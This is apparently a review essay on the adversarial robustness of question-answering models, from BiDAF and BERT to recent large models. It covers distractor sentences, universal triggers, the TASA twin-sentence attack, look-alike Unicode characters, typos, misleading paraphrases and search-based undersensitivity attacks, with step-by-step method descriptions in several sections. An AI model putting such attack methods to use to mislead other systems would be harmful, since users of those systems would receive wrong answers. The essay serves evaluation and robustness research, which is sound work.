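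Of the questions that the combined BiDAF system got right in spite of the distractor, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions it got wrong. Short questions, with eight words or fewer, made up 32.7% of the successes but only 11.8% of the failures. Changing one word in a short question removes much of its overlap with the distractor, while a long question keeps most of it. We would expect both patterns if the models compare word overlap with the question and the real answer sentence sometimes has more of it. These are only correlations, but they fit the 96.6% figure well.

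### What changed with BERT

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tested the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, and included Match-LSTM for comparison. The scores are exact match, which is usually lower than F1.

| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent, selected against the same model |
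|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 60.8% | 30.0% | 24.8% |
| BERT | 82.5% | 64.6% | 55.9% |
| XLNet | 85.2% | 67.7% | 61.6% |
| RoBERTa | 85.8% | 70.3% | 61.5% |

Under AddOneSent, Match-LSTM lost half of its score and BERT lost 22%, or 18 points. BERT with a distractor in the passage did better than Match-LSTM without one. This large improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT only matched words more efficiently than its predecessors. Still, BERT's loss from one irrelevant sentence is several times what people lose, although the human figure is in F1.

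The comparison doesn't show that pretraining alone caused the improvement. BERT is also far larger than Match-LSTM and uses self-attention instead of an LSTM, and Aspillaga and colleagues did not test a BERT-sized network without pretraining. The BiDAF scores they list are identical to the F1 scores that Jia and Liang had published, so they don't belong in a comparison of exact match.

AddSent scores are hard to interpret without knowing which model was used to select the added sentences. When Aspillaga and colleagues selected the worst sentences for BERT, it scored 55.9%. It scored between 61.7% and 62.8% on sentences selected against the Match-LSTM and BiDAF systems, only two or three points below its score on random sentences. Reusing sentences chosen to fool BiDAF will therefore make BERT look about six points more robust than it is on its own worst cases.

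The same problem is worse for AddAny. BERT's exact match never fell below 68.8% on the AddAny strings, which had sharply lowered the older models' scores. All of those strings came from searches against Match-LSTM and BiDAF, and they transferred poorly even between those two. Single BiDAF got 4.8% F1 on strings built against it and 57.1% on strings built against single Match-LSTM. Aspillaga and colleagues ran no such search against BERT, so we can't tell from its AddAny score how it would do on strings built against it.

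One of their examples shows that a distractor may need little resemblance to the question to mislead a model. The question was "What company took over Edison Machine works?" and the correct answer was General Electric. The added sentence was "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well." All three pretrained models answered "Stark Industries". XLNet gave that answer a probability of 43.3%, BERT 75.5%, and RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three on ordinary SQuAD, 99.9%. Since all candidate answers in a passage share one softmax, the 99.9% means only that RoBERTa scored "Stark Industries" far above the other candidates in that passage.

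In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string, or trigger, that would make a model give a chosen answer to every question of one type when added to the front of any passage. With one trigger, BiDAF answered exactly "new york" to 46.7% of all "where" questions in the SQuAD development set. Results on other models varied a lot, and the same trigger worked on 5.9% of questions for a BiDAF that used word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained model that came before BERT. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, their triggers worked on BiDAF every time for "who", "when" and "where". This is good evidence that BiDAF relied on finding a span of the right type next to suggestive words. They did not test BERT, so their experiments don't show whether it did the same.

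### Training on questions without answers

Training on SQuAD 2.0, which includes misleading unanswerable questions, seems likely to help models resist distractors. To test this, Tran and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0 and added distractor sentences to the passages of answerable questions.

Their sentences come from an automatic version of AddOneSent without the human corrections, which lowered their quality. Of the 100 the researchers inspected, 44 were fluent and meaningful, 25 were meaningful but awkward, and 31 were meaningless. In one case, the program treated "kind" as an adjective and changed "kind of company" to "unkind of company". The researchers report no human scores on the altered items, so the results are best read as comparisons between models.

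Training on SQuAD 2.0 instead of SQuAD 1.1 changed the kind of error the models made but did not reduce their loss of F1. BERT lost about the same amount with either training set, while RoBERTa lost 26.8 points after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 21.0 after SQuAD 1.1. BERT went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.7% of the questions after SQuAD 1.1 training, but on only 10.9% after SQuAD 2.0 training. With SQuAD 2.0 training, it went from a right answer to abstaining on another 14.7%, and RoBERTa did so on 20.5%. Both errors score zero F1 on an answerable question, although a user would often prefer no answer to a false one.

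So Tran and colleagues made the models always return their best span instead of abstaining. The table shows F1 on answerable questions before and after the attack.

| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, free to abstain | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4% → 63.8% | 78.4% → 55.2% | 88.5% → 69.6% |
| RoBERTa | 91.5% → 70.5% | 84.8% → 58.0% | 91.4% → 75.1% |
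| SpanBERT | 91.5% → 68.6% | 85.8% → 58.9% | 91.3% → 75.8% |

When forced to answer, the SQuAD 2.0 models match the others on the original passages, so their whole shortfall there came from abstaining too often. With a distracting sentence added, they score higher than the others, by 5.8 points for BERT and 7.2 for SpanBERT. Tran and colleagues call this "hidden robustness". I think the gain is modest, since BERT with SQuAD 2.0 training still loses 18.9 points to a distractor when forced to answer, compared with 24.6 without that training.

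On the 871 questions where the SQuAD 2.0 BERT model had switched from a right answer to abstaining, its next choice was often wrong too. It scored 42.5% F1, compared with 46.1% for the SQuAD 1.1 model on the same questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the SQuAD 2.0 model, because the researchers selected these questions by its failures. Still, its overall advantage has to come mostly from other questions.

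A larger problem is that forcing the model to answer only makes sense if the question has an answer. The researchers knew that every question in this experiment had one, but questions from the public may not, and a model forced to answer gets every unanswerable question wrong. When BERT was free to abstain, it scored 72.2% on unanswerable questions. On an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 without any attack would be about 75%, and forcing it to answer would cut that to about 44%. A threshold between letting the model abstain freely and always forcing an answer might keep part of both advantages, but the researchers did not try one.

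The option to abstain also makes it hard to measure an attack on unanswerable questions. When Tran and colleagues added distractors to these, BERT's score fell only from 72.2% to 69.3% because two larger changes partly cancelled out. The model switched from correctly abstaining to giving an answer on 10.4% of the questions, and from giving an answer to abstaining on 7.4%. The second change raises the score, although quite possibly the distractor only made the model less confident in its answer.

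The advantage of SQuAD 2.0 training carried over to other datasets, again when models were forced to answer. Averaged over five datasets and three models, distractors lowered F1 from 54.5% to 39.3% for models trained on SQuAD 1.1 and from 53.7% to 42.3% for models trained on SQuAD 2.0. The drops were largest on Natural Questions, from 60.6% to 27.6% and from 59.8% to 32.3%, respectively. HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one paragraph, was the exception. The SQuAD 2.0 models scored lower on it both before and after distractors were added, mainly because of SpanBERT's scores.

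### The negation attack

Tran and colleagues suspected that training on SQuAD 2.0 had taught models a shortcut that makes them abstain even when the answer is still in the passage. A model using this shortcut would find the sentence that overlaps most with the question and abstain if that sentence doesn't fit. To trigger the shortcut, they designed a program that writes a distractor sentence by putting "not" before the first adjective in the question, changing the answer, and turning the result into a statement. For example, one question asks what choice "is typically left independent", and the answer is "encoding". The added sentence repeats the question's wording but says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent".

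With this sentence in the passage, BERT's F1 fell from 84.8% to 24.2%, and the other two models lost nearly 60 points each. BERT switched from a right answer to abstaining on 45.4% of the questions and to a wrong answer on 17.7%.

BERT's starting score of 84.8% differs from both of its earlier scores, which were 88.5% in the table and 78.4% when the models were free to abstain. The 78.4% is the right comparison, because the models could also abstain in this experiment. The set of questions may differ, since the program only works on questions with an adjective and an answer that it can change, but the most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the rows for BERT and RoBERTa. Under the negation attack it gives starting scores of 84.8% for BERT and 78.1% for RoBERTa, while its earlier results for models free to abstain are 78.4% for BERT and 84.8% for RoBERTa. The shares of questions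 that each model got wrong before the attack are reversed in the same way. If the rows were swapped, BERT fell from 78.1% to 21.0%, nearly as large a drop.

The many abstentions are consistent with the suspected shortcut, but they don't rule out other causes. Tran and colleagues did not run the negation attack on models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so we can't tell how much the extra training contributes. The negated sentence also keeps nearly every word of the question, whereas AddOneSent replaces several. This closer overlap alone could explain a larger drop.

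Validity is less certain here too. In the researchers' sample of 100 negated sentences, 43 were fluent, 49 were meaningful but awkward and 8 were meaningless. One of the awkward ones reads, "The most not important type of Norman art is preserved in churches frescos." A reader could easily take that as a badly worded competing answer to a question about the most important type. Nobody collected human scores on these items, so it is unclear how much of the 60 points is due to the models.

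### Changing the answer sentence as well

A model can draw its answer from either the distractor or the sentence that contains the real answer, so weakening the real answer sentence should make the model choose the distractor more often. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an attack named after its "twin answer sentences".

The first experiment measured how much the smaller BERT depends on the words that a question shares with its answer sentence. Deleting the shared content words from the answer sentence lowered F1 by 16.7 points, while deleting everything except those words and the answer lowered it by only 1.8. For the question "In what city is the Moscone Center located?", the second deletion reduced the answer sentence to "Was located San Francisco".

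The attack then uses a program to replace the shared words in the answer sentence with synonyms, so that "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". It also adds a copy of the original sentence to the end of the passage, keeping the shared words but changing the names and the answer, as in "Charlie investigated". At each step, the attack keeps the five candidates that most reduce the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

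With both synonyms and an added sentence, BERT's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 88.2% to 50.9%, and the large SpanBERT's fell from 94.0% to 65.5%. The two changes contributed about equally. BERT scored 67.7% with only the synonyms and 70.9% with only the added sentence, and these separate losses of 20.5 and 17.3 points add up to about the combined loss. The comparison is rough because the program could not produce an attack for every question, and the number of items varied from 5,646 to 9,559.

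In another variant, the added sentence kept the true answer and changed only the names, and BERT scored 68.9%. The 18-point gap arises because F1 compares only words, not their place in the passage, so a model that selects "San Francisco" in a false sentence still gets a full score. Ordinary SQuAD scores can hide the same kind of mistake.

Cao and colleagues showed 150 of the changed items to people, who judged the recorded answer still correct in 79.1% of them. For an older attack that only adds a sentence, the share was 85.9%. If about a fifth of the changed items had a wrong recorded answer, these invalid items could account for as many as 20 of the 37 points lost. The true share of invalid items is probably smaller, because people sometimes reject the recorded answer on unaltered SQuAD questions too, and the researchers did not include any as a control. Either way, the score of 50.9%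 understates how well BERT did.

The same BERT scored 64.6% on a set of 3,560 AddSent items. Jia and Liang sampled only 1,000 questions, so this set must contain several versions of many questions and is not the worst-of-five test that the name AddSent implies. The 14-point gap between the two attacks therefore reflects a stronger attack, items that are less valid and a search aimed at BERT itself, but how much each contributes is unknown.

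Passage length also matters. On NewsQA, which uses long news articles, the twin sentences lowered BERT's score only from 65.6% to 53.5%. One altered sentence and one new one are a small part of a 700-word article.

### Added text and larger models

Much larger models still lose accuracy when distracting sentences are added to the passage. Meta tested its Llama 3 models on Jia and Liang's sentences. The largest of these models has 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as the smaller BERT. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports question-answering scores "substantially lower" than on the unaltered questions. The same models showed no such loss on a test of deliberately misleading paraphrases.

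*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gave GPT-4 a harder test, with whole fake paragraphs added and questions that require facts from several places. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1% to 79.9% with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1% to 77.0% with four. The smaller BERT's F1 fell further after a single added sentence, but the GPT-4 test used only 250 questions from a different dataset.

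In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of adding text that resembles the question from the effect of adding any text. On MuSiQue, another test that requires combining facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 87.3% without additions, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with text that a language model had written to resemble the question. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell less, from 85.0% to 64.3%. The drop of "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract is in a small model's harmonic mean over eleven tests. Very low scores pull a harmonic mean down sharply, and one of that model's scores had fallen below 1%.

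A model that reasons step by step could work out that a sentence is irrelevant before it answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and found that adding one red herring lowered scores by 11 to 14 points, whether or not a model reasons by default. The paper concludes that reasoning gives no protection. That is true of the points lost, but the reasoning models started much higher, so they lost a smaller share of their score.

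None of these later tests repeats Jia and Liang's comparison with people, but one had human reviewers check its questions. *EXCISE* (2026) adds a single distracting sentence to multiple-choice medical questions, and two reviewers who looked at 100 of them found none in which the sentence changed the correct option. In the two models the researchers analysed, each with about 8 billion parameters, the distractors worked most often on questions where the model had only narrowly preferred the right option to begin with.

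## Misspellings and rewordings that leave the answer unchanged

Misspellings and rewordings, unlike distractor sentences, don't add a rival answer to the passage. A person will usually give the same answer as before, so a model that changes its answer is oversensitive. Researchers have tested changes ranging from one extra word in the question to noise in every word of the passage, and BERT's score drops by anywhere from almost nothing to 77 points.

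### How a misspelling changes the tokens

When a word is not in BERT's vocabulary, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the remaining letters. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) explains that this splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which keeps the meaning, but splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e".

Swapping two neighbouring letters can break up a word in the same way. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives an example from the tokenizer of a later language model:

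- "development" is a single token.
- "develpoment" becomes four tokens: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment".

A person can still recognize "development" with two letters in the wrong order, but the model receives four vectors for fragments of the misspelled word, none of which is the vector it learned for "development". Its later layers can recover the word only from these fragments and the context.

In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) added typos to sentences for a sentiment test. Adding extra letters did the least harm, and hitting the wrong key did the most. The researchers point out that "robustnesss", with an extra "s", still contains the tokens "robust" and "ness", while "inspird", a slip for "inspire", is split into "ins", "pi" and "rd".

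The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a 2022 test of how misspellings change the tokens in two French versions of BERT. The test compared the tokens of 100 misspelt words from each of three fields with the tokens of the correct spellings. The average similarity was 19% for legal texts, 27% for emails and 39% for medical texts, so the tokens had little in common.

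### Noise in every word of the passage

Aspillaga and colleagues applied five kinds of noise to passages from SQuAD 1.1, which they also used for their tests with distracting sentences. They left the questions unchanged and edited the recorded answers to match the noisy passages, so a model didn't lose marks for selecting a misspelt answer. The table gives exact match for the large versions of the three pretrained encoders and for the older Match-LSTM.

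| Noise | "expression" becomes | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Match-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | expression | 82.5% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 60.8% |
| Real human typos | (varies) | 47.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| Two letters swapped | exrpession | 33.8% | 43.0% | 46.1% | 17.8% |
| Inner letters shuffled | esroxiespn | 28.6% | 31.9% | 32.2% | 20.2% |
| One wrong key | exprwssion | 23.1% | 27.2% | 30.4% | 9.4% |
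| All letters shuffled | rsnixpoees | 5.5% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.1% |

These drops are much larger than those from a distractor sentence, but the noise is also far heavier because it changes every word. The human typos are a partial exception, since the researchers took them from collections of corrections that people had made online and could replace a word only if the collections contained a misspelling of it. The other words stayed clean, which may be one reason why this noise did less harm. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest another reason: the models had probably learned useful vectors for common misspellings during pretraining.

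Match-LSTM did about as well with two letters swapped as with all the inner letters shuffled. This makes sense for a model that looks up whole words, because it treats all unknown words the same way, however small the error. RoBERTa did much better with the swaps than with the shuffling (46.1% against 32.2%), presumably because a small error more often leaves some of a word's usual tokens intact.

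The researchers did not expect one wrong key to hurt performance more than a swap, which moves two letters. They suggest that swaps may leave a word's tokens closer to the original or may be more common in the pretraining text, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Does noise break reading or only word matching?

One of their examples is the question "Who was delegated command of the Mongol forces against the Jin dynasty?" With the inner letters shuffled, the passage says that Maluqi "was given cmmnoad of the Monogl focres angisat the Jin dytasny". Of the content words the question shares with this sentence, only "Jin" still matches. A program that finds answers by matching words would lose nearly all its clues, so we would expect it to score low.

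But we would also expect a low score from a model that understood ordinary English well and had never learned what "cmmnoad" stands for. The noise both removes the matching words and obscures the meaning, so the drop alone can't show which loss matters. Aspillaga and colleagues added no noise to the questions. Misspelling each word the same way in both the question and the passage would be one way to separate the two losses, because it would restore the matches and leave the meaning obscured.

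Lost word matches between the question and the passage seem to explain only part of the damage from misspellings. In the TASA experiments, deleting the content words that the answer sentence shared with the question lowered the smaller BERT's F1 by 16.7 points. Swapping letters throughout the passage lowered the larger BERT's exact match score by 48.7 points. The comparison is rough because the models and metrics differ, but the second drop is much larger.

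Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, provide better evidence that unfamiliar tokens are the main difficulty. They trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on ordinary text and one on text with the inner letters of every word sorted alphabetically, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the ordinary model averaged 71.2% and the scrambled one 67.5%. With four times as much training, the scrambled model reached 70.9%. The ordinary model got no extra training, so this last comparison is unequal, but the scrambled spelling clearly didn't prevent learning.

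Sorting the letters gives each word the same scrambled form every time, and two words rarely end up alike. "Form" and "from" do, but only about 0.1% of the distinct words in a large British corpus share a scrambled form with another word. The model can therefore learn "ebddeimng" as a new word. Sperduti and Moreo point out that a scrambled word may be an arbitrary new token to BERT, with no visible link to the original. In Aspillaga and colleagues' test, BERT received such tokens for the first time when it had to answer.

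This makes the noise tests weak evidence about comprehension. They do show a practical limit of the models, since people can read words with jumbled inner letters, though more slowly. But Aspillaga and colleagues did not test people on their noisy passages, and few readers would recognize a scrambled word like "rsnixpoees".

Later models can recover even that kind of text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested whether models could restore passages in which the letters of every word had been fully shuffled. GPT-4 removed about 96% of the damage, measured in single-letter edits, compared with about 73% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 13% for the open model Falcon-180b. Fully shuffled text therefore still contains most of the information a reader needs, although BERT could use almost none of it.

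### Look-alike letters and a model that reads characters

A model that builds its word vectors from characters might handle misspellings better. In *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021) compared BERT with one such model, a BiDAF model that used ELMo. They altered the passages at three levels but left the answers unchanged. The table shows how many of roughly 10,000 SQuAD questions each model got wrong.

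| Change to the passage | BiDAF with ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,732 | 1,732 |
| 25% of characters replaced | 7,879 | 4,028 |
| 25% of words replaced | 5,039 | 2,981 |
| Sentences paraphrased by a program | 3,737 | 1,766 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT is more robust than the ELMo model. BERT made fewer errors in every row, and the character noise added about 2,300 errors for BERT and 4,100 for the ELMo model. But BERT also started with fewer errors, and its count grew by a slightly larger factor, 2.3 compared with 2.1. The word noise added about 1,300 errors for each model.

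The researchers created the character noise not by adding typos but by replacing letters with Unicode characters that look the same on a screen, a trick used in phishing and spam. Two people who compared the altered text with the original couldn't tell them apart. But a program treats a look-alike as a different character, and reading text one character at a time doesn't help if the characters are unfamiliar. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a character-based model handles ordinary misspellings better.

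The researchers also added the same noise to none, half or all of the training examples. With look-alikes in half of them, BERT's errors on the altered passages fell from 4,028 to 1,931, close to the 1,732 it made on clean text. With look-alikes in all of them, errors fell only slightly further, to 1,856. This fits the idea that unfamiliar tokens caused most of the problem.

Training on the word noise hardly helped, reducing BERT's errors only from 2,981 to 2,858. This noise replaced words with near neighbours in GloVe, and in one passage "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". When two people checked 100 altered passages, the meaning had survived in only 65% of the cases with word noise. Some of these errors are therefore not clear failures of the model, and training cannot restore information that the noise removed from the passage.

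The paraphrases kept their meaning more often (83%) and barely hurt the model's performance, but the program had not changed the sentence containing the answer. For 1,000 questions, Wu and colleagues then identified the five words in each passage whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in the right answer, and had the program paraphrase the passage without using those words. F1 fell from 90.0% to 84.6%.

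Their example suggests that some of this drop should not count against the model, because the paraphrase removed the evidence for the answer. The question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", and the original passage credits Demaryius Thomas with 105 receptions. The paraphrase mentions Thomas's yards and touchdowns but omits his 105 receptions. The model switched to another player, which does not match the recorded answer.

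### Typing and speaking the question

People who use a question-answering system usually type or speak the question, while the passage comes from an edited source. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, therefore left the passages clean and put the errors in 1,190 SQuAD questions. For each source of error, they made an artificial version and one that involved people. In the typing test, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed, so they couldn't correct it. In the speech test, three people read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them.

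| Version of the question | BiDAF with ELMo, F1 | BERT, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Retyped by people | 73.3% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Typos added by a program | 63.8% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Spoken by a synthetic voice | 70.3% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Spoken by people | 62.5% | 67.1% | 73.6% |

The program's typos lowered BERT's score four times as much as the human ones, mainly because there were more of them. The program misspelt about 25% of the words, while people misspelt about 9%. The drop also depended on which words were misspelt. BERT lost 11.7 points when the program misspelt all the nouns and adjectives, and 6.7 points when it misspelt only function words, such as articles and pronouns.

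This is also a fairer test of reading words by their characters than the look-alike letters. BiDAF with ELMo lost about as much to the program's typos as BERT did, and plain BiDAF, which also uses characters, lost more. RoBERTa lost the least, an advantage that was not visible on the original questions, where it had scored no higher than BERT.

Speech was harder, and the recogniser got about 31% of the words wrong. Some questions were no longer valid because the recogniser had changed their meaning. For example, it replaced "Panthers" with "Santa's" in "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT had answered correctly when they were written but not when they were spoken, and found that 28% had become meaningless and another 10% had lost a name.

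In 14% of these cases, however, the question was identical to the original except for punctuation. Removing the punctuation from the written questions lowered BERT's F1 by 5.1 points, and adding a question mark to the end of the recognised questions raised it by 6.5. A missing question mark doesn't change the answer, so BERT is clearly oversensitive here, though the problem is very easy to fix.

Sun and colleagues found a far larger drop from a single typo in the question. The smaller BERT's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 88.2% to 60.5% when the typo was in a randomly chosen word, and to 45.9% when it was in the word that most affected the model's prediction. Exact match fell from 80.4% to 35.6% and 23.6%, respectively.

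One typo lowered BERT's score by 28 points in Sun and colleagues' test, while Ravichander and colleagues' program, which would misspell two or three words of a ten-word question, lowered it by only 11. The difference probably comes from how the typos were chosen. Even if Sun and colleagues' procedure picks the word at random, it generates many typos for that word, runs the model on them, and counts a success as soon as one changes the answer. Their scores therefore measure how often a damaging typo exists, not how often a person would make one.

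### Filler words and ordinary paraphrases

Rewordings that use only correctly spelt words avoid the problem of unfamiliar tokens. Sen and Saffari made a very small change, adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb of each question, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". They tested the smaller BERT after fine-tuning it separately on each of five datasets.

| Dataset | Original questions, F1 | With a filler word, F1 |
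|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6% | 69.5% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5% | 67.6% |
| NewsQA | 60.1% | 54.8% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7% | 56.5% |
| QuAC | 33.3% | 31.2% |

Sen and Saffari report drops of 2 to 5 points, but by their own figures the drop is 6.1 points for SQuAD 2.0 and 5.9 for Natural Questions. Some of the loss may come from the model abstaining more often, which the overall scores don't show.

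The researchers also note that filler words did more harm than training on a version of SQuAD 2.0 in which half of the answers were random. The model scored 69.5% with filler words and 73.9% after the random-answer training. But the 73.9% covers only answerable questions, on which the ordinary model scored 78.5%, so the random answers caused a loss of 4.6 points. Filler words caused a loss of 6.1 points, so they still did more harm, but by 1.5 points rather than 4.4.

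Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, tested fuller rewordings. They trained a network to rewrite a question to include a suggested word or phrase, took the suggestions from a paraphrase database, and kept only rewrites that another program rated as very similar to the original. Two crowdworkers then rated each of 3,000 paraphrases. The researchers accepted a paraphrase only if both workers agreed that it meant the same as the original, and used at most one per original question, which left 1,062 questions.

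These questions were chosen without running any question-answering model, so the set isn't biased towards BERT's weak points. BERT's F1 fell 3.2 points, from 90.8% to 87.6%, and its exact match fell from 83.6% to 79.8%, a net loss of about 40 questions out of 1,062. Two older models, DrQA and BiDAF, lost 2.0 and 3.3 points of F1. BERT was more accurate than both, but not clearly less sensitive to rewording.

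The errors can look arbitrary. In one passage, growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe has "flattened". A model correctly answered "flattened" when asked what was "happening to" subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, but it answered "growth" when the wording was changed to "going on with".

Machine translation also rewords questions, but less reliably. Ravichander and colleagues had their questions professionally translated into other languages, then machine-translated them back into English. BERT scored 80.0% F1 on the questions translated back from German and 71.0% on those from Thai. Of 100 questions from Hindi that BERT failed only after translation, a Hindi speaker judged 30 to be true paraphrases. The other 70 had changed in meaning or become ungrammatical, so most of these failures weren't oversensitivity.

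### Paraphrases written to mislead

Gan and Ng also wrote 56 paraphrases by hand to mislead the models. They looked for a wrong answer of the right type in the passage, then reworded the question using words that appeared near that answer. According to one passage, Doctor Who instalments "have been televised since 1963" and the series was filmed for HDTV from 2009. A model answered "2009" when asked in what year Doctor Who began being shown in HDTV, but "1963" when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

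BERT's F1 on these questions fell from 89.3% to 63.2%, DrQA's from 81.0% to 48.9% and BiDAF's from 81.6% to 38.3%. BERT answered 46 of the 56 questions with an exact match before the change and 32 after it. With so few questions the size of the drop is uncertain, but a loss of 14 is unlikely to be due to chance.

These paraphrases work much like distractor sentences, except that the rival answer was already in the passage. They are better evidence of word matching than the misspellings, because the model knows every word and only the overlap between the question and the two candidate answers changes. Their validity is less certain, because crowdworkers had approved the 1,062 ordinary paraphrases but Gan and Ng report no such check on these 56. "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" seems fair, if a little clumsy, but "televised since 1963" might well mislead a hurried reader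 too. Without human scores, we can't tell how often people would make the same mistake.

### Realistic errors and stress tests

Of all these experiments, the retyped questions come closest to ordinary use, and they lowered BERT's score by only 2.8 points. The drop may be slightly smaller for careful typists, who would normally notice and correct some of their mistakes, and larger for people typing on a phone. The spoken questions are also realistic, but their results depend on the 2021 speech recogniser as much as on BERT, and a better recogniser would make fewer errors.

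Gan and Ng's ordinary paraphrases are realistic in that no one chose them to fool a model, but the filters kept only rewordings very close to the original question. People who have never seen that question will phrase it more freely, so the loss of about 3 points may underestimate the effect of everyday variation.

The rest are stress tests. Aspillaga and colleagues warn that some of their noise is far more aggressive than would be expected in real use, and they treat the score with human typos as a rough lower limit for performance on real misspellings. Look-alike letters would matter mainly if someone were trying to deceive the system. Sun and colleagues present their typos as natural. Each typo is natural on its own, but people don't search for the most harmful one when they mistype. Similarly, a person might write any of the 56 misleading paraphrases, but people's rewordings would seldom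 hurt the model so consistently.

Misspellings still change how current language models split words into tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token but becomes "you" and "neg" when mistyped as "youneg". *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how typos affect 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its typo-generating program imitates slips on real keyboards, and people judged its English typos more natural than random ones. The program leaves numbers unchanged because a typo in a number can change the right answer.

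With one typo for every ten words, close to the rate in the retyped questions, the English scores changed little. Averaged over several tasks, they fell from 62.3% to 58.8% for the Qwen models and from 57.5% to 55.8% for OLMo, but rose from 56.4% to 57.5% for Gemma. The rise suggests that differences of about a point may be due to chance. More typos did more harm. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters averaged 76.6% over four languages with one typo for every ten words and 61.9% with seven.

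## Changes to the question that should change the answer

Misspellings and paraphrases don't change the right answer, so a model does well on those tests if it keeps its original answer, which it can do by ignoring the words that change. Suppose a passage describes how the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo", and a model answers "San Mateo" to any question that contains "renamed". A typo in "Caroline" can't affect this model, because it never uses the name. It would look robust, but it would also answer "San Mateo" if the question named a different fort. To expose this undersensitivity, researchers have to change the question so that the old answer becomes wrong.

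Training a model to keep its answer when words are replaced by synonyms can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference, using sentences with random synonym swaps. Attacks that used synonyms to change BERT's verdict then succeeded 11% of the time instead of 37%. But attacks that swapped in an antonym, which should usually change the verdict, left it unchanged 63% of the time instead of 57%. For RoBERTa, this rate rose from 56% to 67%.

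This trade-off can be avoided. Another training method cut BERT's synonym errors to 22% and left its antonym errors roughly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on both synonym and antonym swaps, its antonym errors fell to 34% and its synonym errors to 26%. These are not reading comprehension results, but they show why a fix for oversensitivity should also be tested on changes that should alter the answer.

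### Searching for a question that the model ignores

Welbl and colleagues built such a test for span extraction. Their program looks for an altered question to which the model gives its old answer with even higher probability:

1. It collects names and other words from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 training set and sorts them by type. This gives about 5,100 named entities (people, places, dates and so on) per type, and about 2,300 words per part of speech.
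2. It replaces one entity in the question with another of the same type, or one word with another of the same part of speech. It tries a random sample of replacements, up to 256 per round in the larger searches.
3. It runs the model on each altered question q′ and compares the probability of the old answer y with its probability under the original question q. With t for the passage, the attack succeeds if P(y | t, q′) > P(y | t, q).
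4. If no question succeeds, it keeps the five with the highest probability and alters them again, for up to six rounds.

At the largest setting, the program can run the model up to 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times for one question. It skips questions on which the model already abstains, because altering them would probably leave them unanswerable.

The larger BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability rose to 99%.

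With entity swaps, the search succeeded on 44.0% of SQuAD 2.0 questions when it tried 32 replacements per round, and on 54.7% when it tried 256. With word swaps, it succeeded on more than 60% after one round of 32 replacements, and on 95% when the search was larger. On NewsQA, the search with entity swaps succeeded on 34.2% to 37.3% of questions for the smaller BERT.

These figures are hard to convert into everyday error rates because the search can try thousands of questions and needs only one to succeed. But the search doesn't count cases where the model keeps its old answer with slightly less confidence, even though those answers are just as wrong.

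The search does not guarantee that the altered question has a different answer, so Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind by hand.

| Altered question | Entity swaps | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: unanswerable, or has a different answer | 84% | 51% |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Still has the old answer | 5% | 15% |

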